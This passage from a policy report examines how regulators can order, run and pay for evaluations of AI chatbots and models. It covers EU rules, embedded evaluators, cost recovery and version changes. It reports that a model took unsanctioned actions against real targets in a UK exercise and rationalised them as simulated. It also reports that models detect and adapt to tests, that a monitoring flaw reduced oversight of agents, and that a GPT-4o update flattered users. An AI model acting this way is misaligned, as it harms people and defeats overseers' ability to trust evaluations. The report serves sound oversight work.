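| Logs | How often do real users at risk get such replies? | Privacy law and deleted conversations |
| Weights | What happens inside the model when it gives such a reply? | Needs specialists, and theft would be serious |
| Source code | When does the filter run, and for which users? | Reveals little about the model's own behaviour |
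| Staff and internal systems | What did the company know, and does its monitoring work? | Depends partly on candour |

Testing with two kinds of access can show more than testing with either alone. If the chatbot gives 20 dangerous replies in 1,000 conversations through its public interface, and 200 in 1,000 when testers switch off the filters, the filters are stopping most of the dangerous replies. The provider could probably reduce the remaining failures by improving the filters. But users of an unfiltered product built on the same model could face a rate closer to the higher one.

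Source code determines what most software does, but a model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. These are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them how the model will answer a suicidal user. Testers with the weights can run experiments on the model's internal workings, for example to look for signs that it detected the user's distress before giving a harmful reply. They would need the source code to find out whether the system's filter covers every language.

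Some faults are almost impossible to find from outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, found in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to people without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

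Removing safeguards can make a test dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the British exercise in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company applies to its generally released models. The institute had also deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. An authority that orders similar access would have to make sure it could contain the model.

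### What the Commission can demand

Articles 2 to 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 govern access to general-purpose models and the choice of outside experts. They don't cover the Commission's separate power to order access to a chatbot as a system.

Under Article 2, a decision requesting access must specify the tools and components the Commission wants, as well as the technical means, conditions and deadline. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, response time and volume. These requirements can determine whether a test is feasible. For example, a test of 3,000 conversations with 50 user messages each involves 150,000 messages, which would take more than ten days if the provider allowed ten a minute.

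The European Commission can ask for API access, internal access, source code, weights, and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model. Under the regulation, access may include but is "not limited to" every level that the provider gives its own employees, so the Commission could ask for more access than any employee has, provided that it suits the aims of the evaluation.

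The provider must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. "Other" presumably covers contract terms, such as a usage policy that forbids testers to raise the subject of self-harm. "Materially" allows reasonable security measures. A provider could probably require testers to work in a secure room, but probably could not limit them to an hour a day there.

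The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test conversations would learn what officials suspected and could train the model to handle those conversations. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also recommends against logging, to protect the integrity of tests. Without logs, however, a provider may not notice if somebody steals the testers' credentials, and can't later check the testers' account of what the model said. The Commission would need to keep its own complete records.

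Article 3's 12-month check on an expert's contracts covers work for any provider, including competitors. But a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert previously, and must assess the expert's information security before appointing them. It may end the appointment if a material change casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

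Article 4 provides for a call for expressions of interest that states the selection criteria. The Commission can use a call to create a standing list and appoint experts from it without a further selection procedure, which would save time in an urgent case. It can also hire experts through EU procurement procedures or directly appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel. A provider might well object if the Commission appointed a panel member who had just voted for a qualified alert about the same model.

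The AI Office is also developing a scoring system for the outside evaluators who help providers meet their own duties. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says these evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The AI Office could presumably apply similar criteria to the experts it appoints itself.

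### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluation, which Amodei has proposed. Outside evaluators would work inside a company, with access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. The AI Office wants to know what qualifications and access the evaluators should have, how long they should stay, what they may publish, and on what grounds a provider may delay or redact their reports.

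Much of the case for embedding evaluators rests on the summer's incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's own controls, for example whether its monitoring covers every use of a model or how staff respond to a warning.

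Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose continuous assessments of how companies use AI internally. Evaluators would examine how companies monitor and restrict their internal AI agents, and whether models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar body. If that failed, particularly serious concerns should eventually go to a government body.

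Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This is like turning a complaint into a testable question, except that the company supplies the claim. Apollo, which tests models for covert attempts to undermine their developers, warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

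Companies have tried embedding only on a small scale. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

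In November OpenAI announced a larger pilot with four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Such a review could help an authority decide how far to trust the results a provider submits.

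An embedded evaluation would be excessive as a first response to the self-harm complaints, because testers could measure the failure rate sooner through the public interface. An embedded evaluation would be more useful for finding out why the company's monitoring missed the failures. The Commission can demand employee-level access to a model without the provider's consent, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose. A voluntary agreement with the company can give embedded evaluators a broader task.

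### Secrecy, security and independence

Companies worry that evaluators will overhear trade secrets and take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workspaces, company-owned devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. Some senior US bank examiners already face a one-year restriction on working for banks they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator may pose less risk than an employee who is free to move directly to a competitor.

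Evaluators may also find things that help people sue the company. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. In a voluntary scheme, companies can avoid this risk by refusing to be evaluated, which puts those that cooperate at a disadvantage. A legal power to order evaluations reduces that unfairness because companies can't simply refuse.

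Security concerns partly favor embedding testers at the company. If testers work remotely, an attacker who steals their credentials might copy the model's weights or remove its safety controls. On-site testers can use a locked room and company devices. When European Central Bank inspectors visit a bank, they get a lockable workspace and read-only access to relevant systems. The risk is still greater when testers need to examine the controls that contain a company's agents, since details of those controls would be useful to an attacker.

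Independence is harder to secure because the company controls the evaluators' access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose payment doesn't depend on the findings. It also calls for companies to admit several organisations with different views, and to protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. Evaluators should be able to communicate directly with the company's board.

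OpenAI's pilot falls short of its chief executive's promise of "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators. According to Apollo's account of the terms, which he quotes, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence from its staff, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

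These agreements could also complicate an order from the Commission. If it ordered an evaluation of an OpenAI model in spring 2027, all four organisations in the pilot would have had recent contracts with OpenAI. Appointing them would raise doubts about their independence, but they include some of the most experienced evaluators. The Commission could use them for technical advice and have experts without such ties grade the results.

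### What a test can miss

Small changes in wording or settings can change a result. A chatbot might respond well when a user says plainly that they want to hurt themselves, and badly when the user hints at it in slang. Results can also vary between runs of the same test. In the British exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, so a tester who saw only one of those runs, picked at random, would have had a 79% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

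Some failures appear only in real use. A chatbot may make a lonely user more isolated over several months without ever giving a reply that meets the definition of a failure. Charnock and colleagues note that models may influence users in systematic ways that are hard to detect from individual conversations. Testers could look for such patterns in logs, if privacy law allows, but they would still need evidence of what happened to the users.

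Models can also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users. Such behaviour may also be getting harder to catch. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models, reports that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

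It is unclear how much a model changes its behaviour when it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the online critic cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's own audit of the released Mythos 5.2. The audit found internal signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The critic objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

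Bad behaviour remains strong evidence even if the model thinks the situation isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the British incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. A provider therefore can't dismiss a bad result merely by showing that its model suspected a test.

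### What each result allows an authority to do

If the test produces 18 or more failures, the authority can conclude that the chatbot exceeds the limit in conversations of the kind tested, but not that it injured a particular user or that the provider broke the law. The authority can require a correction if the result also establishes a breach. If an evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the provider to reduce that risk. If the result shows a danger but no breach or systemic risk, the authority can press the provider for a voluntary fix and alert regulators that enforce other laws.

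The authority's response should match what the test found. Failures that occur only in long conversations would justify requiring the provider to make those conversations safer, but would rarely justify withdrawing the whole product unless the provider couldn't fix them. If the failures occur only when testers remove the filters, the authority would need further evidence before restricting the filtered chatbot.

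If the evaluation finds three or fewer failures, the authority can close the case on that question, but it can't declare the chatbot safe, because the result covers only the version, languages and kinds of conversation tested. If the model may have recognised the test, the authority should compare the result with real conversations before closing the case. If the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine and finds no grounds for one, it must close them by a formal decision. It can reopen them if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

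If there are 4 to 17 failures, the authority has not shown whether the rate is above or below the limit. It could run another 2,000 conversations and judge all 3,000 together, counting 42 or more failures as above the limit and 19 or fewer as below it. The original plan should provide for this extension, because each extra look at the results increases the chance of a false alarm. An inconclusive result wouldn't by itself justify interim measures, which require an apparent breach of the Act. But if the result is inconclusive because a model's provider restricted access, the Commission can fine the provider for the restriction and demand access again.

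## Who pays for an ordered evaluation

The authority that orders an evaluation may have to pay for it, or it may be able to bill the company. Some laws allow this only if the evaluation finds that the company broke the law, while others make the company pay in every case. The whole industry can also share the cost through a levy.

| Who pays | Company's expected payment | Authority's expected cost | Example |
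|---|---|---|---|
| The authority | €0 | €2 million | Evaluations of models under Article 92 of the AI Act |
| The company, if it broke the rules | €0.4 million | €1.6 million | EU market surveillance |
| The company, always | €2 million | €0 | Test orders under the US Toxic Substances Control Act |
| The industry | Its share of the levy, tested or not | €0 | Fee under the EU's Digital Services Act |

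The table leaves out what the company spends on giving testers access, which it normally has to bear itself.

### When the authority pays

The US road-safety agency NHTSA tests vehicles with money from Congress, and a manufacturer whose car passes owes nothing. Some authorities also pay for the product they test. JUSLINE's *§ 25a Bgld. BPMG 2016 Kostentragung* (2016) requires an authority in the Austrian state of Burgenland that can't return a sample of a construction product to refund what the company paid for it, or half the retail price if nobody can establish the purchase price.

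If the authority pays for the evaluation, companies that have done nothing wrong don't bear the cost, and the testers don't depend on the company they are testing for their fee. But an authority with €6 million a year for testing can afford only three evaluations at €2 million each, however many products it suspects.

### When the company repays the authority

Article 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets each member state decide whether its authorities may reclaim from a company all the costs of their activities "with respect to instances of non-compliance". These costs can include testing and storage.

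Before the EU regulation existed, the German Product Safety Act that contained the founded-suspicion clause required authorities to charge for inspection and testing if a product failed. Kreis Gütersloh's *Produktsicherheitsgesetz* reproduces an extract of that Act. German states still set such charges. For example, North Rhine-Westphalia's fee schedule, as amended in GV. NRW. (2021), has an entry for the cost of product checks under the current Market Surveillance Act. An Austrian federal law on JUSLINE likewise requires the authority to order a company to pay for a check that its product fails.

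The authority has to pay for the evaluation up front and may wait years to be repaid if the company appeals. It may never get the money back from a company that has gone bankrupt or has no assets in the EU.

The wording of Article 15 also leaves room for dispute. If an authority investigates five suspected breaches and proves one, the company could argue that it owes only the costs connected with that one. An authority that wants its money back should therefore record the time and testing costs for each allegation separately.

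Styria, another Austrian state, charges the person who prompted a check of a construction product if the product complies and the check was that person's fault (JUSLINE, *§ 17 StBauMüG Kostentragung*, 2013). Such a rule could discourage companies from inventing complaints about a rival's chatbot, but it could also discourage ordinary users from complaining. A legislature that copied it should therefore limit it to people who knowingly submit false evidence.

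### When the company always pays

When the EPA orders tests of a chemical that may present an unreasonable risk, the manufacturers pay for them even if the chemical proves harmless. The reasoning is that a company that profits from a chemical should pay to find out its effects.

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets companies that make the same chemical share one test instead of each paying for their own. One manufacturer, or a group, runs the test, and the others can apply for an exemption but must then reimburse whoever ran it. If the companies can't agree on the amounts, the EPA sets a fair share for each, taking account of market share. If a test costs $1 million, companies with 50%, 30% and 20% of production would normally pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. A company that starts making the chemical within about five years of the results can also owe a share.

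A closed AI model usually has only one developer, so there is nobody else to share the cost of testing it. But dozens of companies may sell access to the same downloadable model, and a legislature could divide the cost among them.

### When the industry pays

Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover its estimated costs of supervising them. The Commission divides the total mainly according to each service's average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year, so one with a net income of €10 billion pays at most €5 million. The Commission set total fees of about €45 million for 2023, the first year.

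A company that made a loss pays nothing, and the other companies make up the difference. Meta has complained that this leaves profitable companies with a disproportionate share of the bill, even when a loss-making service has many users or takes up a lot of the Commission's time.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions addressed to individual companies, but it should have used a delegated act, a form of general legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block. The rulings left the levy itself intact, and the court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

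The AI Act contains no such levy, and the Commission may use the Digital Services Act fee only to cover supervision under that law. It therefore couldn't use X's fee to pay for an evaluation of Grok under the AI Act. If legislators created a levy for AI, users would be harder to count than they are for platforms, because many people use a model through other companies' products without knowing which model it is. Revenue from AI might be easier to measure, but under a levy based on revenue, developers that give their models away would pay little or nothing.

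### Skilled-person reviews in the United Kingdom

When a British regulator orders a skilled-person review, the company under review pays the outside expert. Financial regulators have used such reviews for more than two decades, and the Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom a similar power.

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on any matter on which it could demand information, which means anything it reasonably needs for its work. The regulator may want to diagnose a problem, monitor a risk or check that a firm has compensated its customers properly, and it doesn't have to suspect a breach.

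The firm usually chooses the expert and signs the contract, but the regulator must nominate or approve the expert. Since 2013 the regulator has also been able to appoint one itself, for example if it doubts that the firm will be objective. The firm pays either way, but if the regulator appoints the expert, it pays them first and recovers the money from the firm as a fee. The firm's suppliers must also help the expert, which would matter for an AI product that runs on another company's servers.

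According to its published figures, the FCA has commissioned several dozen reviews in most recent years, each costing between tens of thousands of pounds and several million. Under its handbook, the FCA should consider the cost to the firm and whether another tool would do. It may also consider its own resources, so a shortage of staff can be a reason to commission a review.

Under section 104 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require an expert's report to help it identify or assess a possible failure to comply. If it considers that a provider may be at risk of such a failure, it can also require a report to understand that risk. Ofcom can appoint the expert itself or require the provider to appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. If Ofcom appoints the expert, the provider must pay the expert directly, and the expert can recover the money through the courts. Ofcom has had this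 power for only a few years, so it has far less experience of such reviews than the FCA.

| | Section 166 | Section 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | FCA or Prudential Regulation Authority | Ofcom |
| Trigger | Information reasonably needed for the regulator's work | A possible failure to comply, or a risk of one |
| Who appoints the expert | The firm, with the regulator's approval, or the regulator | The provider, with Ofcom's approval, or Ofcom |
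| Who pays | The firm | The provider |

A reviewer can still criticise the firm that pays it. In 2014 the FCA commissioned a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. In 2016 the consultancy Promontory delivered its final report, which found widespread inappropriate treatment of those customers. But the review took more than two years, and the public saw the full report only in 2018, when a parliamentary committee published it. A chatbot developer might release several new models in that time.

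### What the AI Office can charge for

If the AI Office evaluates a chatbot as a system and finds a breach, it can recover its costs, but the AI Act contains no power to charge a provider for an evaluation of its model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 75a, which lets the AI Office "fully reclaim" the costs of supervision and enforcement for systems "with respect to instances of non-compliance", including "human and technical resources". That phrase should cover officials' time, computing and the fees of outside experts. The AI Office doesn't need a member state's permission to do this, whereas a national authority does under Article 15.

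Article 75a limits this right to the systems the AI Office supervises. The rest of the amending regulation doesn't extend it to Article 92. The European Commission's current text of Article 92 has no clause on costs, and neither does the Commission's implementing regulation on model evaluations.

The better reading of the AI Act is that the Commission pays for its own staff and experts when it evaluates a model, even if the provider turns out to have broken the law. An EU institution needs a clear legal basis to impose a charge. The Commission might argue that Article 15 of the general market surveillance rules provides one, but Article 74 of the Act applies those rules to AI systems, and Article 94 extends only the procedural rights in Article 18 to model providers. Legislators could easily have added Article 15 there if they had wanted it to apply to models.

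The Commission can't fund model evaluations from fines on systems, because those go into the EU's general budget. But providers already pay for much of the testing of advanced models, since Article 55 requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk. If a provider has skipped a test, the AI Office may save money by pressing the provider to run it and then checking the results.

Even for systems, the AI Office will often be unable to recover any of its costs. If an evaluation confirmed that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice but found no breach of the Act, the AI Office would pay the full cost.

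A settlement might also leave the AI Office to pay for the evaluation. If the AI Office closed an investigation by accepting binding commitments, it would have no decision establishing a breach to support a claim for its costs. It could ask the company to include repayment in its offer, though the Act doesn't mention this.

### The provider's own costs

Cost-recovery rules cover what the authority spends. The provider also has to pay engineers to set up access, lawyers to check the order and security staff to supervise testers. It may have to set aside computing capacity and build a secure room. These costs depend partly on how much access the Commission demands and how quickly.

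The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to reimburse a model's provider for any of this, and it doesn't specify whether the provider may charge testers its normal price for using the model. The provider could argue that officials should pay like other customers, but a bill large enough to shorten the test would arguably breach its duty not to let any constraint materially impede the evaluation.

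If the provider in the €2 million example also spent €300,000 on access, its expected total cost would be €300,000 if the authority paid for the evaluation, €700,000 if the provider repaid the authority only after a breach, and €2.3 million if the provider always paid. Even when the authority pays for the evaluation, a compliant provider therefore still has to pay for access.

### What frontier evaluations cost

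Developers and authorities seldom publish the cost of a single evaluation, but some budgets give an idea of the scale. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating general-purpose models. The tender had six parts, averaging about €1.5 million each, and most covered particular risks, such as loss of control and cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also funds research, has had a budget of about £66 million a year.

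Running an existing test can be cheap. In 2025, researchers led by a group at Princeton University spent about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, on 21,730 runs of AI agents covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Human work often costs more. METR needed skilled people to spend more than 1,500 hours attempting its 189 software and reasoning tasks so that it could compare AI agents with humans.

Testing the chatbot in 3,000 conversations of 50 exchanges each would cost about €6,500 in computing, assuming prices of €5 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and €25 per million written. The model would write about 38 million tokens and read about 1.1 billion, because it rereads the earlier messages before each reply.

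Each conversation would contain about 11,500 words and take about 45 minutes to read. If two clinicians read every conversation at €100 an hour each, grading would cost €450,000, about 70 times as much as the computing. The authority could have another AI model screen the conversations and give the clinicians only a tenth of them, which would reduce the bill to €45,000. But the screening model might miss dangerous replies, so the clinicians would also have to check a random sample of the rest.

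Tests that need inside access cost more. Six people working inside a company for four months, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI, would cost about €480,000 at an assumed €20,000 per person per month. It is therefore plausible for an evaluation to cost €2 million if it needs specialists in several fields and a secure place to work, but that would be a lot for checking a chatbot's advice through its public interface.

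### How the rules affect the authority

An authority that pays for its own tests has a reason to choose them carefully, but also to avoid expensive ones. German authorities can normally take product samples free of charge, but if an inspector buys a product under a false identity, the authority gets the price back only if the product fails. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states in federal lawmaking, objected in *Gesetz zur Neuordnung der Marktüberwachung* (2021) that this ties up money in authorities' budgets, so they can't test expensive products as often as cheap ones. It argued that authorities should choose products by risk, regardless of price.

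The Bundesrat offered no figures, and the states had an interest in the outcome because they fund the authorities. Still, the argument probably applies even more strongly to AI, because the most capable models are among the most expensive to test and the AI Office can't recover any of the cost.

Letting the authority recover its costs when it finds a breach helps less than it may seem to. If each evaluation has a 20% chance of finding one, ten evaluations at €2 million each would cost €20 million in advance and recover an average of €4 million. The rule can also distort which cases officials choose. Suppose they can test either a chatbot with a 60% chance of a minor breach or one with a 10% chance of a breach that might be endangering lives. The expected net cost is €0.8 million for the first and €1.8 million for the second, so officials who are short of money may choose the less important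 case. They may also be tempted to look for a technical breach just to get the money back.

If the company always pays, the authority can order tests without worrying about their cost, but it also has no financial reason to avoid pointless ones. Ten such evaluations would find two breaches on average, and the eight compliant companies would pay €16 million between them. An authority with this power therefore needs other limits, such as a duty to show why cheaper evidence would not be enough. The EPA has such a duty, and it lost the case over its bird test because it had not met that duty.

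A levy gives the authority money in advance and doesn't reward it for finding breaches. Officials may have less reason to control their spending, since the industry pays, but a cap and a published budget can reduce that risk.

### How the rules affect the company

A company that doesn't pay for the test has little financial reason to help finish it quickly. If the authority's specialists cost €100,000 a month, a company that takes three extra months to provide working access adds €300,000 to the authority's bill. Legislators could discourage this by letting the authority charge the company for delays it causes, whatever the test finds.

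If only companies that break the rules pay for the evaluation, a company that expects to pass can cooperate at little risk. A company that expects to fail has another reason to fight the finding, but a €2 million bill will seldom determine whether a large developer does so. A model provider with annual turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million under the AI Act, so it would fight the finding anyway.

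If the company always pays for an ordered evaluation, it has a strong reason to prevent the order. It might answer questions fully and run its own tests early, or it might challenge the order in court. Once the evaluation starts, the company will want it to be short and narrow. That can save time if the company provides good access, but officials should be wary of proposals to drop tests of long conversations or less common languages merely because they cost more.

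### When the company pays the testers

Testers who depend on a company for their income may hesitate to criticise it. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

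The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. But it suggests that a company can fund honest testing if it doesn't choose the testers or control their pay. For an AI evaluation, the company could pay a fixed sum into an account held by the authority, which would then choose the experts, approve the test plan and pay the experts regardless of what they found. This would protect the results better than a section 166 review in which the firm picks the expert, even if the regulator approves the choice.

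### Small companies and open models

A €2 million bill is 0.02% of annual turnover for a company with €10 billion, but 40% for one with €5 million. For the smaller company, paying could be worse than the corrective measure the test might lead to, and the threat of an order alone could make it leave the market.

The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for smaller companies for breaches involving AI systems, but the right to reclaim costs in Article 75a has no such ceiling. The AI Office would still have to act proportionately, and a small company could argue that a bill for the full amount was excessive, but a fixed cap would be more predictable. The EPA charges small businesses a fifth of its normal administrative fee for a test order, though they still have to pay for the test. A cap tied to turnover would work better for AI evaluations. At 0.5%, the company with €5 million in turnover would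 owe at most €25,000, and public funds would cover the rest.

For an open model, the authority can download the weights and test the model on its own computers, so the developer may have to do almost nothing. But the developer may have no revenue to pay for experts. If the law made the developer pay regardless, a university group could owe €2 million for a model that companies were profiting from. It would be fairer to charge the companies that sell products built on the model, if the authority can identify them. If most people ran the model on their own computers, the authority would have to cover the cost itself.

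## How an order applies to software that changes after release

An evaluation can take months, and the provider of a chatbot may change it several times before the testers finish. Suppose a regulator receives a complaint about version A on day 0. The provider releases version B on day 20, the regulator orders an evaluation on day 30, and the provider releases version C on day 45.

The regulator has to test version A to find out whether the complaint was accurate and whether the provider was breaking the law at the time. It has to test version B, or version C from day 45, to find out whether users are in danger now. If the provider says version B fixed the problem, the regulator has to run the same conversations on A and B to check.

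Version A went out of service ten days before the order, so the regulator can test it only if the provider kept a copy. The regulator should therefore ask the provider to keep a copy in its first letter about the complaint, even if it does not yet have grounds for an evaluation. Storing a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes two terabytes, which costs about $50 a month at typical cloud prices. The provider also has to keep the instructions, filters and software that surrounded the model, because the user complained about the whole product.

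### What can change without a new name

| Component | Example of a change | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider retrains the model to sound friendlier | The provider, and business customers who choose between dated versions |
| Instructions | A new line tells the chatbot not to flatter users | The provider, and the public if the provider publishes them |
| Filters | A filter for talk of self-harm becomes less strict | The provider; users notice only blocked replies |
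| Tools | The chatbot starts searching the web | The provider and most users |
| Memory | The chatbot starts drawing on past conversations | The provider; users can see some of what it has stored |
| Routing | Some questions go to a different model | The provider, and users if the screen shows the model's name |

Routing matters when complaints involve distressed users. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a model other than the one the user had chosen. A tester who calmly asks about lithium might therefore get an answer from a different model than a user in crisis would.

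Two people using a chatbot at the same time may also have different versions, because providers release updates gradually and try them on small groups first. The date and time of a conversation may therefore not identify the version, in which case the regulator needs the provider's record of that conversation. Answers can change even when every component in the table stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that faults in the systems that ran Claude had made some of its answers worse for several weeks.

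In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both long obsolete, and found that the model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

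Users therefore had at least three versions in less than a week: the old model, the new model, and the new model with different instructions. All three were called GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released five major updates under that name in a year. Someone who complained on Saturday would have been describing a product that no longer existed by Wednesday. An official who opened an account on Wednesday to check the complaint would probably have found little wrong. Outsiders might not have known about the update, because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not proactively announce it.

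OpenAI's checks had not stopped the release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The company suspects that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. An evaluator who tested those changes one at a time could have missed it too.

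An ordered evaluation could not have protected users during those few days, but it could have been useful afterwards. Testers could have compared the three versions to measure how much the new instructions helped and to check whether the older model had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. A regulator could check the first promise by comparing the company's public announcements with its internal record of changes.

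### When a changed product counts as new in law

The AI Act's main test for a changed system is "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change made after release that the provider did not plan in its original conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

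A company becomes the provider of somebody else's system if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or turns an ordinary one into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants. Under the amended Article 25(2), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

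None of this helps much with complaints about a general chatbot. The definition depends on requirements that apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider can retrain an ordinary chatbot or remove a filter without needing a new assessment.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a different test for models. A model's life begins with its main training run, and anything the same provider does to it afterwards is part of the same model. If versions A, B and C all come from one main training run, an order that names the model should therefore cover all three. If the provider built version C from a new training run, C is a different model, and the Commission might have to make a new decision before testing it. An order should name both the product and its underlying model so that the provider can't avoid it by replacing one of them.

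A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. This rule is easy to apply, but computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the original computing, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

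The Code of Practice ties reassessment more closely to changes in risk. A company that has signed it must update its risk report for a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for considering the systemic risks acceptable no longer hold. Further training or new tools can undermine those reasons. If the company is deliberately making such a change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

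These duties depend on the provider recognising that a change matters. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and a company that believes this has no reason to redo its assessment. The duties also cover only systemic risks, which probably don't include ordinary bad advice about medication.

A software change can also lead the European Commission to reopen a closed case, because Article 6(2) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lists a significant change in a model's systemic risks as a ground for reopening. Other grounds include an ineffective corrective measure and a provider's breach of a binding commitment. The article introduces these grounds with "including", so the Commission could probably rely on others. The Commission can examine a new version without reopening the old case, by ordering a separate evaluation whenever the conditions in Article 92 of the AI Act are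 met.

### Checking whether Tesla's Autopilot update worked

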